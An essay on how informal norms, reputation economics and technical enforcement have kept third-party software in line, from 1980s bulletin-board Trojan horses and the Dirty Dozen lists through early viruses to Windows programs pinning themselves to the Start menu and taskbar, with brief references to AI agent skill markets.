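# Informal norms and technical enforcement in open software ecosystems, from early PCs to AI agent plugins

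## Two ways to keep programs well behaved

A software ecosystem consists of a platform, the outside publishers who write programs for it and the users who install them. Examples include Windows with its desktop programs and a web browser with its extensions. Programmers depend on package registries such as npm and PyPI, public stores where their tools automatically fetch reusable code. The newest ecosystems are markets for agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that tell an AI agent how to do a task. A publisher in any of them may be a large company, a hobbyist or an anonymous account.

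For decades most such programs have run unsandboxed, meaning with all or nearly all the powers of the user who started them. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* recounts that Windows 95 had to stay compatible with MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the early 1980s, so any program could do anything to any data on the machine. A card game could read or delete the user's tax records. Some destructive programs did enormous damage. The Chernobyl virus, which hid in unused space inside other programs' files, infected an estimated sixty million computers. But Second Thoughts puts the gap between the first personal computers and the time when viruses became a serious problem at 10 to 15 years, and even after that, ordinary programs from ordinary publishers left users' files alone, although nothing in the system forced them to.

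Either something outside the system restrained the publishers, or they had no wish to do harm. To judge how much each contributed to their good behaviour, it helps to specify what a system can enforce and what it leaves to people.

### What the system can enforce

Technical enforcement means that the system itself controls what a program can do. Its strongest form is the sandbox, which limits the files, devices and network addresses a program can reach. A browser runs games in a sandbox, so a game can draw on the screen and save its own scores but cannot open the user's documents folder, even if its publisher wants it to.

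Permissions determine what a program or user may do. A phone, for example, shows a prompt before a map application can read the phone's location. On Windows XP, permissions depended on the user's account. An administrator could do anything to the computer, while a user with a limited account could not always install software. The programmer Jeff Atwood complained in Coding Horror's *Full Trust can't be trusted* that Windows XP automatically made the first named user an administrator. Its settings panel also displayed a warning that older programs might not work properly under a limited account, which gave users a reason not to choose one.

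Code signing ties a file to a publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature for the program, and the user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone tampers with an installer on its way to the user, the check fails and the system shows a warning. A valid signature is evidence that the publisher's key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't limit what the program can do, so a correctly signed program can still delete the user's files.

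Screening means checking programs by hand or by machine, before or after a store lists them. A store might run each new submission through a virus scanner and have an employee try it out. Here too, the program keeps all its powers once it runs, so harmful code that stays dormant during the check can still do damage later. Unlike a sandbox, which protects users even from publishers nobody suspects, screening works only when a person or scanner spots the problem.

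All four measures work best against malicious programs, which are meant to harm the user, for example by stealing passwords or destroying files. Abusive programs are harder to deal with because they serve the publisher against the user's interests while claiming the user's consent. An example is adware that comes bundled with a free game and fills the screen with advertisements. Coding Horror quotes a news report in which the head of Dell's US consumer business said that customers had agreed to the spyware on their machines, in language deep inside a licence agreement, and so "in some ways it ties our hands because we can't legally interfere". Permissions don't solve the problem either. Atwood expected publishers of free file-sharing software to tell users how to run the installer as administrator, and expected users who wanted the music to do it.

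### Neighbours, customers and courts

In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998) distinguished four constraints on behaviour, any of which might restrain a publisher. Law works through the threat of punishment after the fact. Norms work through the expectations of more or less everyone in a community, who make life unpleasant for people who break them. The market works through price. Architecture is the world as a person finds it, such as a wall that blocks the view whether or not anyone approves of looking. Online, code constrains people in the same way.

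In a software ecosystem, code in this sense is technical enforcement. Norms and the market work together, because users who hear that a program is bad both criticise it and stop using it. An informal norm is therefore a shared rule of conduct that people uphold through reputation, criticism, exclusion or lost business. Law is a third force, and courts can fine or imprison even a publisher who doesn't care about his reputation and has no customers left to lose. But legal action requires, among other things, a defendant who can be found and a victim willing to bear the cost. A publisher might drop an adware bundle because his users are furious, which is a response to a norm, or because a regulator has fined him, which is a response to law, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which.

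The forces also depend on one another. Lessig's example is the sale of pornography to children. In a shop, the law, the shopkeeper's conscience and the price all keep children from buying it, and the first two work because a child can't easily pass for an adult. On the internet in 1995, nobody could see who was a child, so the same laws and norms were hard to apply. Law can also act indirectly, by changing one of the other constraints. For example, a statute requiring software stores to verify publishers' identities would make it easier both to track publishers' reputations and to sue them.

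The best-known field study of how far norms can go without law is *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986). It draws on interviews, most from 1982, with rural landowners in Shasta County, California, about what they did when a neighbour's animals strayed onto their land. The county suited the question because its legal rule varied from place to place. In "open range" a cattle owner generally owed nothing for accidental trespass on unfenced land, but in "closed range" he was strictly liable. Since 1945 the county's governing board had been able to switch an area from one to the other.

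The switch did not change how neighbours settled disputes. In both kinds of territory, nearly everyone believed that an owner is responsible for his animals and that a victim should put up with small, isolated losses. People kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom. When an account fell too far out of balance, they began with gossip, and if that failed they might drive the stray cattle somewhere very inconvenient or threaten to shoot them. Complaints to officials, claims for money and lawsuits were more serious steps. In most years, nobody filed a private suit in the county's courts for damage by trespassing livestock.

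Ellickson's explanation is that neighbours there deal with one another on many matters, from water supply to the volunteer fire department, and expect to go on doing so for years. A rancher who is rude about a stray cow therefore suffers for it in other dealings. This pressure didn't work on one large rancher in the study, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He let his herds roam and ignored what the owners of nearby smallholdings thought of him. They complained to the Cattlemen's Association, thinking he would at least care about the opinion of other big ranchers, but he didn't. One neighbour finally sued for $750 and settled for $300 in damages and $100 towards his lawyer's fees, which Ellis's insurance company paid.

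The Shasta County findings may not transfer fully to software. The study grew into a 1991 book, *Order Without Law*. Yngvesson, reviewing it in *Beastly Neighbors*, called its story "a familiar American tale of law avoidance by middle-class neighbors", but most software publishers and users are not neighbours. The typical user knows the publisher only through one program. Ellickson also counts fear of physical retaliation among the major incentives for order in the county, and he learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. A dissatisfied user, by contrast, can uninstall the program and post a complaint.

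### When abuse pays

Strangers who deal with each other only as buyer and seller need a different restraint, and economists have found one in repeat business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces. They considered goods whose quality a buyer discovers only after paying. A seller of such goods can profit once by delivering something worse than promised, but then loses the profit from future sales. At a perfectly competitive price, which only just covers the cost of honest production, there is no future profit to lose, so every seller cheats. Honesty therefore requires a price above cost, and Klein and Leffler describe the extra as a kind of "protection money" that buyers pay. A firm's sunk investment in its brand name also discourages cheating, because the firm forfeits it,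 like collateral, if it cheats.

A simplified version of the condition fits a software publisher. Suppose that a publisher earns *y* dollars a year from honest work and discounts the future at a rate *r*, so that a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) today. If the income goes on indefinitely, its present value is

*y*/(1 + *r*) + *y*/(1 + *r*)² + ... = *y*/*r*.

Now let the publisher consider a single act of abuse that would bring in a one-off gain *G*, perhaps by selling users' browsing histories. With probability *p* the users find out and the whole income disappears. Abuse pays when

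*G* > *p* × *y*/*r*.

Suppose a publisher earns an honest income of $20,000 a year, has a discount rate of 0.1 and faces a 50% chance of getting caught if it abuses its users. Its future income is worth $20,000/0.1, or $200,000, so the expected loss from abuse is $100,000. If the program has a million users, abuse becomes profitable above 10 cents a user, which is a small sum for access to everything on a person's computer.

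Small changes in the publisher's situation also shift the threshold considerably. The figures below keep the number of users at one million and change one other factor at a time.

| Publisher's situation | Threshold for *G* | Per user |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 a year, *r* = 0.1, *p* = 0.5 | $100,000 | 10 cents |
| Chance of getting caught falls to 1 in 20 | $10,000 | 1 cent |
| Publisher badly needs money now (*r* = 0.5) | $20,000 | 2 cents |
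| Publisher plans only one more year of sales | about $9,100 | 0.9 cents |
| Program is free and earns nothing | $0 | 0 cents |

*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) gives the textbook form of the same idea. A seller charges 1 for a product that takes effort *e* to make well. An honest seller earns 1 − *e* in every period, while a seller who cheats earns 1 once and nothing afterwards. The seller stays honest if the discount factor, 1/(1 + *r*), is greater than *e*. This is the inequality above when detection is certain, the gain from cheating is the effort saved, *e*, and the income at stake is 1 − *e*.

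Users' reactions matter as much as their vigilance. In *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the theory, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) list four things that determine how well reputation works: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn from outcomes and from one another, how much the seller values the future, and how sensitive demand is to reputation. The second corresponds roughly to *p* and the third to *r*. The fourth bears on *y*. If half the users would keep the program even after a scandal, because switching is a nuisance or they never read the news, only half the income is at risk and the threshold halves too.

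If a court would impose a penalty *F* with probability *q*, the threshold rises to *p* × *y*/*r* + *q* × *F*. A $50,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed adds $5,000. That is small beside $100,000, but it is the entire deterrent where reputation puts nothing at stake. Technical enforcement mostly changes other parts of the inequality. A sandbox shrinks *G*, since a developer can't sell files the program can't reach, and code signing raises *p* by making it harder to deny who released what.

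In their original model, Klein and Leffler assume that when a seller cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period. They also assume that buyers know who the seller is and that a disgraced firm cannot return to the industry under a new name, and they leave out theft. Each of these assumptions fails somewhere in software, and some of these failures reduce the threshold to zero.

### New names, stolen names and sold names

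A publisher who can open a new account for free has no reputation to lose. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to model a large population in which strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim gets −1. If both cheat, both get 0. Everyone's record is public. When names are permanent, full cooperation can last because people can punish whoever cheated last time. When new names are free, a player can cheat, discard the name and return in the next round as a newcomer.

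Cooperation survives in the model because established players distrust newcomers. They treat every new name badly for a while, and these "dues" discourage players from discarding their old names. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. If a fraction *α* of the players leaves in each period, the best average payoff approaches 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), compared with 1 when names are permanent. When a tenth of the players leave each period, it is about 0.95. The overall loss is modest, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

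The publisher's figures show how dues deter abuse. If a new account could regain the full $20,000 a year immediately, getting caught would cost nothing and any gain would justify abuse. If the account needed two years to win users back, getting caught would cost about $34,700 in present value, and the threshold would return to about $17,400, or 1.7 cents a user. Cabral derives the general condition that a new name must cost more than *e* divided by the discount factor, or sellers will run through one name after another.

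An ecosystem could instead charge for names openly. Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee and find that, where people differ in wealth, a fee high enough to restrain rich members would exclude poor ones. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers," in which an intermediary verifies each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for that person in a given community. Encryption keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it certified. A banned member could then return only under an uncertified name, which others would have good reason to distrust. The scheme requires someone to verify real identities first, which a store does not do if it accepts any working e-mail address.

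Theft gets around the condition. Someone who breaks into a trusted publisher's account collects *G*, but the victim loses the income *y*. The term *p* × *y*/*r* is therefore zero for the thief, which leaves only the legal term, and that applies only if someone can find him. A good reputation makes the problem worse, because the accounts with the most trusting users are the most worth stealing. Distrusting newcomers does not help, since the stolen account is an old one. Package registries have had this problem repeatedly, and there one stolen publisher account can reach every project that fetches the code automatically.

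A trusted name can also change hands legally. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name, in a market where customers cannot see when the name changes owners. In this model, there are always buyers for names, and no equilibrium has only good firms buying the good names. A "bad" firm here is only less able than others. A buyer who intends to exploit customers is a harsher case, and that buyer's profit is easy to calculate.

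Suppose the buyer expects to extract 5 cents from each of a million users, $50,000 in all, before the program's reputation is worthless. A publisher who earns $20,000 a year and plans to continue indefinitely would want $200,000 for the program and turn the offer down. A publisher who plans to quit in a year values the remaining income at about $18,200. One who gives the program away earns nothing and may welcome any offer. So the programs most exposed to this kind of sale are popular ones whose owners make little from them or are tired of them. Many browser extensions fit that description, and buyers have targeted them. The owner need not be dishonest and may not know what the buyer plans to do.

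Forbidding such sales could remove a reason for sellers to behave well. Klein and Leffler point out that a seller whose last day is known has no reason to behave on that day, and that once buyers expect this, trust fails on each earlier day too, back to the present. The prospect of a sale is one remedy, because an owner who hopes to sell a good name keeps it good until the end. Friedman and Resnick credit this result to a later paper by Tadelis. However, Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that when owners can sell their names, good performance earns them less while they are still in business.

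Theory gives only weak support to telling users about the sale, though it seems an obvious safeguard. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) describes equilibria in which customers keep trusting a respected name after seeing it change owners. Their trust is reasonable in that model because competent firms can set themselves apart through the names they buy. Users who click past a notice of new ownership would also keep trusting the program, but with much less reason.

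### Pride, habit and accident

Many people gave programs away in the 1990s, and most of those programs were harmless. This conflicts with the last row of the table, where the condition implies that a programmer with no income from a free program will exploit its users as soon as there is a cent to gain. One reason may be that *G* was small, because a program that read every file on a computer without an internet connection had nowhere to send what it found. Another must be motives that the model excludes, since Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Ellickson met people who did value it, such as a rancher whose cattle had eaten less than $100 worth of a neighbour's corn. The rancher "felt responsible" and had to work hard to make the neighbour take the money. A programmer whose name appears on the opening screen of a free program may well feel something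 similar, and count the esteem of other programmers as a kind of income that *y* doesn't include.

Habit probably restrains programmers more than pride does, and it is harder to observe. The condition describes somebody who weighs abuse against honesty and chooses, but someone writing a card game in 1995 most likely never thought about the user's tax records. Such restraint takes no effort, but it gives no protection against the first publisher who does think of them, and that publisher's success may give others the idea.

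The model also leaves out people who like doing harm. Friedman and Resnick include a few such players, citing computer viruses and worms as examples, and show that a single one is enough to make some forms of cooperation collapse. The law is the only term on the right-hand side of the inequality that matters to a vandal with no honest income to protect.

Programs can also do harm that nobody intended. A bug in an uninstaller can delete the wrong folder, and to the user the result is the same as sabotage. Publishers test more carefully to protect their reputations, but that doesn't help once a faulty version is running. A sandbox would still block the program's access to the folder.

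## Bulletin boards and shareware, 1985 to 1995

MS-DOS users in the 1980s regularly ran programs that strangers had written, with no sandbox to contain them. Many of those programs came from bulletin boards. A bulletin board was typically a single personal computer with a modem, which people dialled from their own computers to exchange messages, play games, download programs and upload programs for others. The system operator, or sysop, usually a volunteer, decided which uploads to offer. Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* put the number of US boards at 3,000 in 1988. Many belonged to FidoNet, a network whose boards relayed messages to one another by phone.

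### Payment on trust

Before IBM introduced its PC in 1981, user groups and boards for other computers passed around small home-made programs whose authors expected no money. Ford writes in *The History of Shareware & PsL* that these groups and boards were also notorious for passing around pirated commercial software. In 1982 two programmers tried to earn money from larger programs while still letting people copy them freely. One was Jim Knopf, an IBM employee who published under the name Jim Button. His database program carried a message that encouraged users to share the program and asked for $10 from those who wanted to join his mailing list, according to the Irish Times' *Shareware 1 please copy me*.

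In *The Origin of Shareware*, on the Association of Shareware Professionals' website, Knopf says the first person to receive the program phoned him almost immediately, having seen a similar request in PC-Talk, a communications program by Andrew Fluegelman. Knopf and Fluegelman agreed to mention each other's programs on their disks. Knopf renamed his program PC-File and asked for $25, to match Fluegelman. In early 1983 Bob Wallace began to market a word processor, PC-Write, in much the same way, and the IT History Society's *Jim Knopf (aka Button)* credits Wallace with the name "shareware". Modems were still slow and expensive, so much of the early copying was on disks sent by post.

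*Jim Button* (Dr. Dobb's, 2000) calls this the honor system. The author trusted users to pay, and users trusted the author's program with everything they had stored. The author had good reason to behave, because users paid, if at all, after trying the program, and they needed an address to send the money to. In terms of the deterrence condition, a successful shareware author had an income to lose and little chance of hiding.

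In *Attitude Adjustment*, Gordon and Chess quote advice from 1989 that sysops should be suspicious of a professional-quality program if it lacked the author's name, address and distribution policy. Checking for these details would not reveal tampering, because authors who urged strangers to copy a program had no control over what they did to it first, and an altered copy still carried the author's name and address.

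### The Dirty Dozen

The advice came from the compilers of the Dirty Dozen, a shared list of files that sysops should remove and users should avoid. Tom Neff issued the first version, with twelve entries, on 20 October 1985. He soon lost interest, and Eric Newhouse, who ran his own board, took over with version 3. Newhouse's *Update History* (1989) gives totals of 103 files in version 5, 166 in January 1987, 200 in February 1988 and 346 by December 1989. These totals overstate the danger because they include pirated copies of commercial programs. Version 8 added 34 files, of which 22 were commercial programs and only nine were Trojan horses, programs that do deliberate damage while passing for something useful.

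At the end of 1987 Tom Sirianni, who ran a FidoNet board, took the Trojan horse information out of Newhouse's list and began a separate edition. In its issue of 27 May 1989, *The Dirty Dozen* (Sirianni, 1989) sorted some 55 entries under three labels. "Trojan" meant a program that damages the user's system on purpose, and "virus" one that also infects other systems. "Careful" covered cases Sirianni had not resolved. One was EMMCACHE, which had damaged at least two hard disks but also had satisfied, registered users.

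The compilers had no laboratory, so checking fell largely to whoever made the report. In *Update Information*, Newhouse (1989) asked for the file's name, size, checksum and a description of what it did. He told people to ask other users about the program before running it again on an empty drive to confirm that it was malicious. Sirianni asked callers to leave a message rather than send him the program, though he might request a copy if they couldn't verify the damage themselves. He tested some files himself and admitted that he relied on hearsay for others. He had never seen VDIR.COM, for example, "although a responsible friend of mine has".

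Filenames were poor identification because anyone could change them. Newhouse expected people to soon upload old Trojan horses under new names, so from version 8 he recorded the size of every new entry. Version 9, in June 1989, added a CRC, a short checksum that a utility computes from the whole contents of a file. Two different files of equal length will almost always have different CRCs. Newhouse pointed out one limit of the method, which is that a program that stores its settings in its own file has a different CRC for every configuration. Altering a single byte of a listed Trojan horse would also have changed its CRC, and lists of malicious skills on ClawHub, an open market for agent skills, have the same problem.

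The list travelled over the same channels as the programs. FidoNet carried a message area named after it, and users of WWIV, another network of boards, could post a warning that reached thousands of people. Anyone could download the current issue from a board, and Newhouse would mail a copy for $10. A US government response team also drew on the list. Orvis and Brown's *CIAC Virus Database* names Sirianni's edition among its sources.

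### Forged copies and feuds

Roughly a third of the entries in Sirianni's May 1989 issue concern altered copies or fake versions of respectable programs. One is a modified copy of PC-Write 2.71, which had scrambled at least ten file allocation tables, the indexes that record where each file is on a disk. Users could recognise it only by its length, 98,274 bytes instead of 98,644. Another is ARC513.EXE, a doctored version of the compression program ARC that appeared normal but overwrote the first track of the hard disk. Wallace could not stop a stranger from using PC-Write's good name in this way. For users who checked it, the published file size served the same purpose as code signing does now.

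Forgers also exploited the fear of Trojan horses. NOTROJ.COM looked like a utility for fighting them, but after a delay it erased the file allocation table of any hard disk it could find and then began to format the disk, while a message on the screen blamed "another program". It left disks alone if they were less than half full, so anyone who tried it on a nearly empty test disk, as Newhouse recommended, would have seen nothing wrong. Sirianni called it the most sophisticated Trojan horse he had seen.

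Hardly any of these programs could have made money for their authors. Most simply destroyed data, sometimes displaying a taunt afterwards. The main exceptions stole from the boards themselves. STRIPES.EXE drew an American flag while it copied a board's configuration file, including passwords, under a new name so that the thief could call back later and download it. Sirianni describes at least four others that copied a board's private files in a similar way. Thieves had good reason to target boards, which accepted calls from anyone, rather than ordinary users' unconnected computers. The lack of a connection probably protected users' private files better than any norm did, but it didn't stop programs that destroyed data.

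The sysops who policed the boards sometimes behaved badly too. The entry for ANTI-PCB describes two sysops who fell out over which brand of bulletin board software was better. Sirianni commented "Let's grow up!" on the feud, which led one of them to write a Trojan horse and upload it to the other, who ran it.

Some Trojan authors seem to have seen themselves as punishing wrongdoers. SUG.COM was offered as a way to remove the copy protection from other companies' disks, but it trashed the user's disk and displayed a message saying that the destruction was evidence of the user's violation. *The Trojan Wars* (Levitan, 1988) describes what appears to be the same program and reports, without endorsing it, a rumour that a copy-protection firm had written it. Unlike Ellickson's neighbours, who shot the offending cattle, SUG.COM destroyed data that had nothing to do with any pirated program.

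### False accusations

Both compilers knew that listing a harmless program by mistake could ruin it and cost a shareware author income. Newhouse warned that a rumour about a Trojan horse "is much easier to START than it is to STOP" and told people to be completely sure before they ruined an author's reputation. He thought many users blamed programs for hard disk failures caused by their hardware. In one case he knew of, a fluctuating power supply had led two ordinary commercial programs to scramble file allocation tables.

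Some people accused DRAIN, a joke program that pretended to pump water out of the disk drive, of being destructive. Someone later released DRAIN2, which played the same joke while it formatted the disk, so users who had learned to ignore the rumours about DRAIN were in more danger. FINANCE4.ARC was labelled "careful" only because a file with a warning that it might be a Trojan horse was going around the boards. FILER.EXE stayed on the list as a Trojan horse, although Sirianni had tested a program of that name without trouble and many sysops had written to report the same result. He now doubted the single complaint behind the entry and told readers that their copy was probably all right.

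The case of Dorn Stickel, whose name appeared on several Trojan horses, is worse. Near the top of the May 1989 issue, Sirianni told readers that someone seemed to be trying to discredit "the REAL Dorn Stickel" and asked them not to take their anger out on him. Further down, the same issue attributes two programs to the "infamous" Dorn Stickel and a third to Dorn W. Stickel, with no caveat. A reader who looked up only those files would have seen the accusation and missed the correction. Sirianni also disclaimed all responsibility for the list's accuracy at the outset. That was reasonable for an unpaid volunteer, but people whose names had been misused could appeal only to Sirianni.

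### What sysops and courts could do

The list had no force unless sysops acted on it. They could delete a file or bar the caller who had uploaded it, and FidoNet's governing hierarchy could expel a board that caused persistent problems. Gordon and Chess, who worked at IBM's research centre, think the threat of expulsion made many FidoNet sysops accountable, even though some boards allowed anonymous accounts. They add that users mostly downloaded from boards they knew well.

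A careful sysop took on the risk of this trust by running suspicious programs first. CompuServe Magazine's *Virus History Timeline* (1990) describes a lawsuit by William Christison, who ran a board in Santa Fe. According to the suit, a caller uploaded a program called BBSMON.COM in May 1988, and it erased Christison's operating system when he tested it before releasing it to his users. The suit alleged that the same caller returned nine times over the following days, sometimes under a pseudonym, and uploaded another program with the same name. Banning a caller achieved little when he could so easily return under another name. Christison asked a federal court for $1,000 for each Trojan horse and an order to stop the man from sending more.

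Such suits were rare, and most of the people prosecuted were easy to identify. In September 1988 a Texas jury convicted Donald Burleson of deleting 168,000 records from the company that had dismissed him. His own access code had turned up in the evidence. The man behind the AIDS Information disk was harder to find. In December 1989 he mailed thousands of disks from London, many to subscribers of a computer magazine. The disks never passed through a bulletin board, so no sysop had a chance to screen them. Virus Bulletin, a British journal, reported that the disk held a questionnaire about AIDS and a Trojan horse that encrypted part of the hard disk's directory. The program then demanded $189. Casilli (2010) recounts in *A History of Virulence* that the payee was a Panamanian company and that police made their arrest after a routine baggage inspection in Amsterdam uncovered the company's rubber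 stamp.

### Viruses and innocent carriers

Sysops and list compilers assumed that the person who uploaded a harmful program was either its author or a careless accomplice. Viruses undermined that assumption because they copy themselves into other programs or onto other disks, so they can spread through people who don't know they carry them. The New York Times' *Computer Systems Under Siege* (1988) noted that reports of actual infections had surfaced only in the previous nine months.

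That February, a subscriber to CompuServe, a large commercial information service, noticed that a newly uploaded file had altered his Macintosh's system software. Neil Shapiro, who administered the forum, removed the file within about a day, after some 40 people had downloaded it, and the uploader lost access to the whole service. But the uploader had not written the virus that the file carried. Richard Brandow, the publisher of a Canadian Macintosh magazine, and a programmer called Drew Davidson had released it to show a message of peace on 2 March, and it had spread into the uploader's file.

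The same virus reached shops through people who meant no harm. According to Time, Brandow put the virus on game disks that a Montreal user group distributed. Marc Canter, a software executive visiting from Chicago, tried one of the disks on his office computer, then used the same computer to review work for Aldus, a Seattle publisher. The virus copied itself onto the disk he sent to Aldus, which duplicated the disk and shipped the copies with its drawing program FreeHand. Aldus had to recall or rework about 5,000 packages, though neither it nor Canter had broken any rule that existed at the time.

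Brandow was one of the few virus authors the community could judge, because he had signed his work. Opinions were divided. Shapiro compared the virus to a burglar's friendly message in lipstick on the wall, and Aldus wanted every Macintosh user to condemn Brandow. Andy Hertzfeld, one of the Macintosh's designers, thought it was just people having fun. Brandow maintained that his message was good for Macintosh users. Public criticism was unlikely to restrain him, because he enjoyed the attention and some respected programmers were on his side.

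More often, nobody knew whom to criticise. When a different virus, nVir, got into Aldus's network that October, a spokeswoman said, "You can't really track it." Tracing a virus could also lead to people who had only carried it. A contributor to Virus Bulletin (1989) heard of more than a dozen companies with the same virus, and in every case someone from the same university had brought it in. Barring these carriers would not have affected whoever wrote the virus.

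Viruses also made the list less useful. A Trojan horse was a single file with a fixed name and size, but a virus could be inside any program. Sirianni noted in the entry for the WOW virus that it added 1,701 bytes to each program it infected. To detect the virus from that increase, a user needed the correct length of every program on the disk, and no volunteer could compile those lengths for all the software in circulation.

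### From lists to scanners

Users therefore needed tools that watched for a virus's behaviour or searched for its code. Many of the first came out of the same culture of giving programs away. Ross Greenberg's FluShot Plus, which was shareware, stayed in memory and raised an alarm when a program tried to alter important system files. Don Brown, an enthusiast in Des Moines, wrote a free Macintosh program called Vaccine in response to Brandow's virus. Robert Woodhead, of the games company Sir-tech, also gave his detector away and asked for donations to buy computer equipment for visually impaired people.

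Commercial antivirus products appeared at almost the same time. In March 1988 an American and a Swedish firm each announced what it called the first commercial protection against viruses. An Israeli publisher sold 4,000 copies of its program before Friday 13 May, when a virus discovered at the Hebrew University was due to destroy files. Scepticism was also common. Peter Norton, a well-known author of disk utilities, called viruses "an urban myth" that April. By August the new industry was quarrelling over who should test its products. John McAfee, the president of InterPath, also led the trade association organising one set of tests, and critics objected that the testers would use a virus simulator he had invented.

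In May 1989 Sirianni was already referring readers of the Dirty Dozen to these products. He recommended InterPath's C-4, which he said could contain every known PC virus. For those who preferred shareware, he recommended FluShot, an older version of which handled 29 of 39 viruses. He did not say who had done the counting. The volunteers had begun to leave detection to specialists, who could collect samples and update their programs as new viruses appeared. Virus Bulletin began in July 1989 and, according to Virus Bulletin (1992), had one subscriber at the start.

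These tools were a weak form of technical enforcement because they ran with the same privileges as the programs they monitored. PKFIX361.EXE, a fake patch for a compression program, sent its commands straight to the disk controller, bypassing the checkers. Someone put a Trojan horse in a copy of FluShot and uploaded it to many boards. By the end of 1993, a virus author called "Neuron" had released a collection of viruses designed to get past McAfee's scanner (Virus Bulletin, 1993).

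Experts already knew of stronger defences. *Computer viruses*, a late-1980s report in NASA's archive, lists hardware memory protection and digitally authenticated programs, but says each gives only limited immunity and also recommends refusing software from untrusted sources. Levitan similarly advised magazine readers to use boards they trusted, keep backups and not rush to try every new program. Waiting protects one user but leaves the risk to others. A Trojan horse is discovered only after someone runs it, and sysops such as Christison took that risk for everyone else.

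### How common were harmful uploads?

No one counted harmful downloads or total downloads across the thousands of privately run boards, so there is no proper estimate of how common harmful downloads were. The only surviving evidence is testimony, and it conflicts. Levitan had met one Trojan horse in more than ten years of regular use, and it wiped his hard disk in 1986. Don Watkins, who administered CompuServe's forums for IBM users, had seen one intentionally harmful program in five years. But Sirianni wrote that users uploaded bad software "to hundreds of boards every day".

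All three may have been honest. CompuServe's administrators checked every contributed program before posting it, and its callers were subscribers whom the company could contact, so Watkins worked in one of the safest places to download software. Sirianni received complaints from all over the country but did not hear from people whose downloads worked.

Estimates of how far viruses spread are no more reliable. Time put the number of infected computers at 250,000 over nine months, but added that nobody knew how far the programs had spread and that security consultants and the computer press both had an interest in making the threat sound dramatic. It wrote that several thousand Macintosh owners had seen Brandow's message, while CompuServe Magazine repeated an estimate of 350,000 people. In August 1989 Virus Bulletin found it very difficult to assess the spread of Datacrime, a destructive virus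 that its staff had already analyzed.

The number of different Trojan horses, at least, was small. Gordon and Chess count 63 in the January 1989 issue of the Dirty Dozen, more than three years after the list began. By 1991, Ford, who ran a library of free and shareware programs, had reviewed many thousands of programs. Most programmers evidently did no deliberate harm, although one widely copied Trojan horse could reach more people than hundreds of obscure games. The figures also can't separate the effects of reputation, pride and how little there was to gain from doing harm.

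By the mid-1990s people were downloading programs from the internet instead, often from sites whose operators they didn't know. Gordon and Chess argue that the Dirty Dozen's method could not work there, because there were too many files to cross-reference and users had no common place to share warnings. In 1995 someone released a fake new version of the compression program PKZIP that tried to delete everything on the current drive. Warnings about it circulated for years, but few people reported having come across it. The Dirty Dozen's message area on FidoNet was still open at the end of the decade, but by then it consisted mainly of advertisements for an antivirus program, a few virus warnings and requests from people who wanted viruses.

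## Windows programs and the user's desktop

Unlike the people who wrote Trojan horses for bulletin boards, who mostly hid their identities, the companies in this case put their own names on their programs. They took space on the user's screen and changed the user's settings without asking, but they did not steal or destroy anything.

Raymond Chen, a programmer who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, has described the dispute from Microsoft's side in a blog and a magazine column. In his 2008 column *The Resourcefulness of Annoying People*, he explains why early versions of Windows let programs manipulate so much of the system. Microsoft assumed that publishers had good reason to behave, because a company that abused its users would quickly lose them all. It relied on this incentive, which Klein and Leffler describe in their theory of repeat business, instead of building barriers.

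### The top of the Start menu

The Windows 95 Start menu had a short list at the top called "Fast items", meant for links that the user had chosen. Windows also gave programs functions they could call to change the list. As Chen (2003) recalls in *Why is there no programmatic access to the Start menu pin list?*, programs "spammed themselves into it every chance they got". They did the same to the Favorites menu in Internet Explorer. The worst installers put icons in every prominent place they could find, and the programs they installed recreated any missing icons each time they ran.

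Windows XP replaced the list with the pin list, and Microsoft deliberately gave programs no function for adding to it. Microsoft also withheld functions for changing the shortcuts in Quick Launch, a row of small icons on the taskbar, and for switching on the taskbar's toolbars. *I bet somebody got a really nice bonus for that feature* (Chen, 2006) lists the ways programmers got around this. Quick Launch was an ordinary folder on the disk, so programs wrote shortcuts straight into it, using an English folder name that was wrong on some foreign versions of Windows. To switch on a toolbar, a program would fake a right-click on the taskbar, move the pointer to the "Toolbars" item and select that toolbar.

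There was a similar contest over autoplay, the feature that opens a program when the user inserts a disc. Windows XP had no function for choosing the default program, but some publishers found where Windows stored the setting and changed it directly. In an update, Microsoft made Windows prompt the user again whenever a new autoplay program appeared. It also changed how Windows recorded the choice, though Chen admitted this was only a temporary obstacle.

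Microsoft sometimes gave in. In *How do I programmatically show and hide the Quick Launch bar?* (2009), Chen says he heard that so many programs were forcing their toolbars onto the taskbar that Windows Vista's developers added an official way to do it. They would rather support one bad practice than dozens of improvised ones. Chen called it the "Taskbar Needle Exchange Program".

Windows 7 made the area beside the clock, a favourite spot for programs, much less useful to occupy. According to Microsoft's *The Windows 7 Taskbar* (2008), the area would show only a few system icons by default, and all others would go into a menu until the user dragged them out. But the taskbar now held pinned programs, and the same post jokingly called it the "beachfront property" of Windows. Microsoft again provided no function for programs to pin themselves. By December 2014, as Chen (2014) reports in *How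 did that program manage to pin itself to my taskbar*, some installers were pinning their programs anyway, typically by operating the user's right-click menu. Chen saw no real way to block this and could offer only guidance. He thought customers' complaints might help, and joked that colleagues could refuse to make room for the installers' developers at lunch.

### Clicks, prompts and policies

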